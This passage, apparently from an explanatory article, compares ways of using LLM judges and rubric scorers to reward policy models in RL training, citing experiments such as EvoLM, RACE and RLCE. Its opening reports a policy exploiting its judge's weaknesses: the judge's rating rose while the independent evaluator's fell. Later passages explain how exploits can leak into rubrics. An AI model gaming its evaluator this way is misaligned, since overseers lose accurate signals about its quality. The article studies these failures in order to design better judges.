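Training with a judge that has its own weights can also make a policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote stories, and a separate judge of the same size chose the better story in each pair for DPO. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the reference evaluator. On this evaluator's Elo scale, the policy fell from 803 to 501, the drop mentioned in connection with URPO. A gap of about 300 points means the evaluator would prefer the peak version's story to the later version's about 85% of the time.

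Over the 140 steps of that decline, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The two ratings are on separate scales, but their opposite directions suggest that the policy was exploiting its judge. The decline was uneven, and the rating was 577 only ten steps before the end, so the exact final figure means little. Larger policies peaked sooner under this kind of judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. Stronger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though each size had only one run.

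In one experiment, the most accurate judge didn't produce the best policy. That judge had trained for 300 steps and agreed with the reference evaluator on 82.3% of a fixed set of story pairs. A version saved after 250 steps agreed on only 79.2%, but training against it produced a better policy.

These results depend on a reference evaluator that has flaws. It matched 79% of the vote-based preferences on human-written stories, and no people rated the policies' stories. In one run with a high rating, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The study shows that a policy can exploit a judge with separate weights, but all the policies and judges were Qwen3 models, so it doesn't test whether a judge from another model family would be harder to exploit.

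### The policy writes the rubric and a frozen model scores

A developer can also merge only part of the scorer. In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B answers prompts and writes a rubric for each one. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model uses the rubric to score the answers. Training alternates between 50 steps of answering and 50 steps of writing rubrics.

A good rubric should help the frozen judge give a better response a higher score than a worse one. Its reward is

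R = 0.7 × (score of better response − score of worse response) + 0.3 × format

where the format term is 1 if the judge can read the rubric and 0 otherwise. With scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and a valid format, the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51.

EvoLM uses no human labels to decide which response is better. Its main method assumes that a current response is better than one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. This assumption is reasonable while the policy is improving. But if the policy has started to exploit the scoring, its newer responses contain the exploit, and the rubric writer earns more reward for criteria that favor the exploit.

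The trained policy averaged 69.3% on 12 tests, compared with 67.5% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. A version with separate networks for answers and rubrics also averaged 69.3%. Using one network for both roles therefore did not measurably lower the average score, and it halved the memory they needed.

The scalar reward model Skywork-RM-V2 produced a much weaker policy, which averaged 59.7%. Yet it was far better at ranking responses, scoring 86.4% on RewardBench 2 compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and small judge.

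The rubrics became more specific during training. For one geometry problem, 80% of the score depended on a criterion that gave the expected answer, an area of 144. The frozen judge then only had to compare numbers, which even a small model can do. But the expected answer came from the same model weights as the policy's answers, and freezing the judge doesn't keep out errors that enter through the rubric. If the model wrongly calculated the area as 140, the judge would reward responses that gave 140.

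In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found another problem with EvoLM's fixed schedule. Through step 800, 27% to 32% of response groups contained only responses with the same score, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. By step 1,000, the figure was 44%.

Their method, RACE, divides the roles in the same way and uses models of the same sizes. It trains the policy only on groups of responses whose scores clearly differ. When varied responses get nearly the same score, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training the rubric writer. It starts a round of rubric training when high, nearly equal scores become common, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

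RACE averaged 73.0% on eight tests, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 63.5% for the policy trained with Skywork-RM-V2. The eight tests leave out HumanEval+, the programming test on which EvoLM had its largest lead over other methods. When RACE kept its filtering but used a fixed schedule, its average fell to 71.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from the timing.

The rubric writer learns from the order given by the old rubrics. Its reward is the new score gap divided by the larger of the old gap and 0.05, limited to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric gave two responses 0.80 and 0.78, a new rubric that gives them 0.84 and 0.80 earns 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, while one that gives them 0.80 and 0.84 earns −0.8, even if the second response is better. When the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule chooses the order, and the rubric writer may learn to widen an arbitrary difference. RACE can therefore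 restore differences in reward without new evidence that they are correct.

### A separate judge trained on the policy's responses

A separate judge can learn a particular writer's mistakes. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before policy training, the policy model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled them right or wrong. The judge trained on about 19,000 of these solutions and was rewarded for matching the labels. It then supplied the policy's rewards without seeing reference answers.

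The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five math competitions after training with different judges:

| Judge | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best separate scalar reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's starting model | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own solutions | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, without judge training | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4% |
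| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4% |

The small model improved by 3.6 points when it served as its own judge, compared with 8.2 points with the best separate judge. Training it as a judge on its own solutions didn't help it, and hardly changed its accuracy as a judge. Aggarwal's team conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the policy.

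The large judge became more accurate on whichever kind of data it practiced on, but only practice on the policy's solutions led to a better policy than no judge training. That gain was only 1.5 points, so the benefit of matching the judge's practice data to the policy is less well established than the benefit of using a larger judge.

The judge learned from solutions by the starting policy and didn't change afterward, so it could become outdated, as Ziegler's team found with their frozen reward model. Repeating the labeling during policy training would address this, but it would require more calls to the labeling model.

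Self-judging looked better on open-ended requests. With Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, slightly above the 43.0% reached with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. The team didn't report a run with the 32-billion-parameter judge on these requests, so it's unclear how much a larger generative judge would have added.

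### A frozen copy of the policy as judge

Freezing a copy of the starting policy keeps its standards fixed during training but leaves its original blind spots in place. Ong and colleagues used this design as a baseline in their experiments on social understanding. Their method, RLCE, uses the same frozen copy to check specific pieces of evidence rather than to choose an answer directly.

Suppose the policy gives two interpretations of a speaker saying "Nice job": praise and sarcasm. The frozen model writes tests that would favor one over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words, and checks each test against the recording. An interpretation's score is the share of tests in its favor that pass, minus the share of tests against it that pass. If one of four tests for praise passes and three of four tests for sarcasm pass, praise scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and sarcasm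 scores +0.5. The policy gets a reward for responses that choose sarcasm.

The table gives the average of three training runs for each method. Each task has its own accuracy measure.

| Task | Before training | Frozen copy judges directly | Frozen copy checks evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Emotion (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Humor (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
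| Preferences (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Direct judging gave small gains on three tasks and a loss on the fourth. Checking evidence did better on all four, although the difference on IntentQA was within the variation between runs. Both methods used the same frozen model, so shared weights alone don't determine which errors a judge misses, and the same model can produce a different verdict when given a narrower question.

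RLCE reversed 43% of the frozen judge's wrong choices on the humor task and 50% on the emotion task. Choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would reverse about half, and these figures leave out any correct choices that the method reversed. The training results are stronger evidence, as is a separate check in which combining 12 tests instead of using one raised the verdict's accuracy from 54% to 69% on emotion and from 56% to 66% on humor.

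The judge's weights can stay fixed, but the method also needs new tests as the policy changes. On PrefEval, where answers are free text, a run that kept the original tests throughout scored 46.6, compared with 77.8 when the frozen model wrote new tests for the policy's latest answers.

### Which errors each design can catch

These experiments involve three kinds of error. The judge may share a mistake that the policy already makes, its standards may slip as training changes its weights, or the policy may learn to exploit a flaw that the judge had from the start. The designs protect against them to different degrees:

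| Design | Mistakes the policy already makes | Slipping standards | Exploits learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy judges itself | Catches those it can recognize but not avoid | No protection without outside labels | May learn to catch them, or to approve them |
| Frozen copy of the policy judges | Catches the same ones as the starting policy, and possibly more with narrower questions | Prevents them | Can't learn to catch new ones |
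| Policy writes rubrics, frozen model scores (EvoLM, RACE) | Misses those that enter the rubric | Fixes the scorer but not the criteria | New rubrics may catch them if the practice pairs are in the right order |
| Larger judge trained on the policy's early responses (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Has the best chance, if its labels are reliable | Prevents them | Misses those unlike its practice data |

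Outside evidence can improve any of these designs. URPO includes human and AI preference rankings in every batch, and Kimi K2 updates its critic on tasks that software can check. Both kinds of evidence can correct a judge even if it shares weights with the policy. The correction is most reliable on material similar to the judge's training data, so rankings of other models' responses may not reveal the errors that the policy itself makes and fails to notice.

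Developers can measure those blind spots before they choose a judge. They can collect the policy's wrong answers to problems with known solutions, then calculate the share each candidate judge approves. This is the judge's miss rate, like the 30% and 75% in the opening example. They also need the approval rate for right answers, since a judge that rejects everything would miss no errors. Repeating the test on responses from later in training would show whether the judge still catches the policy's mistakes after both have changed.
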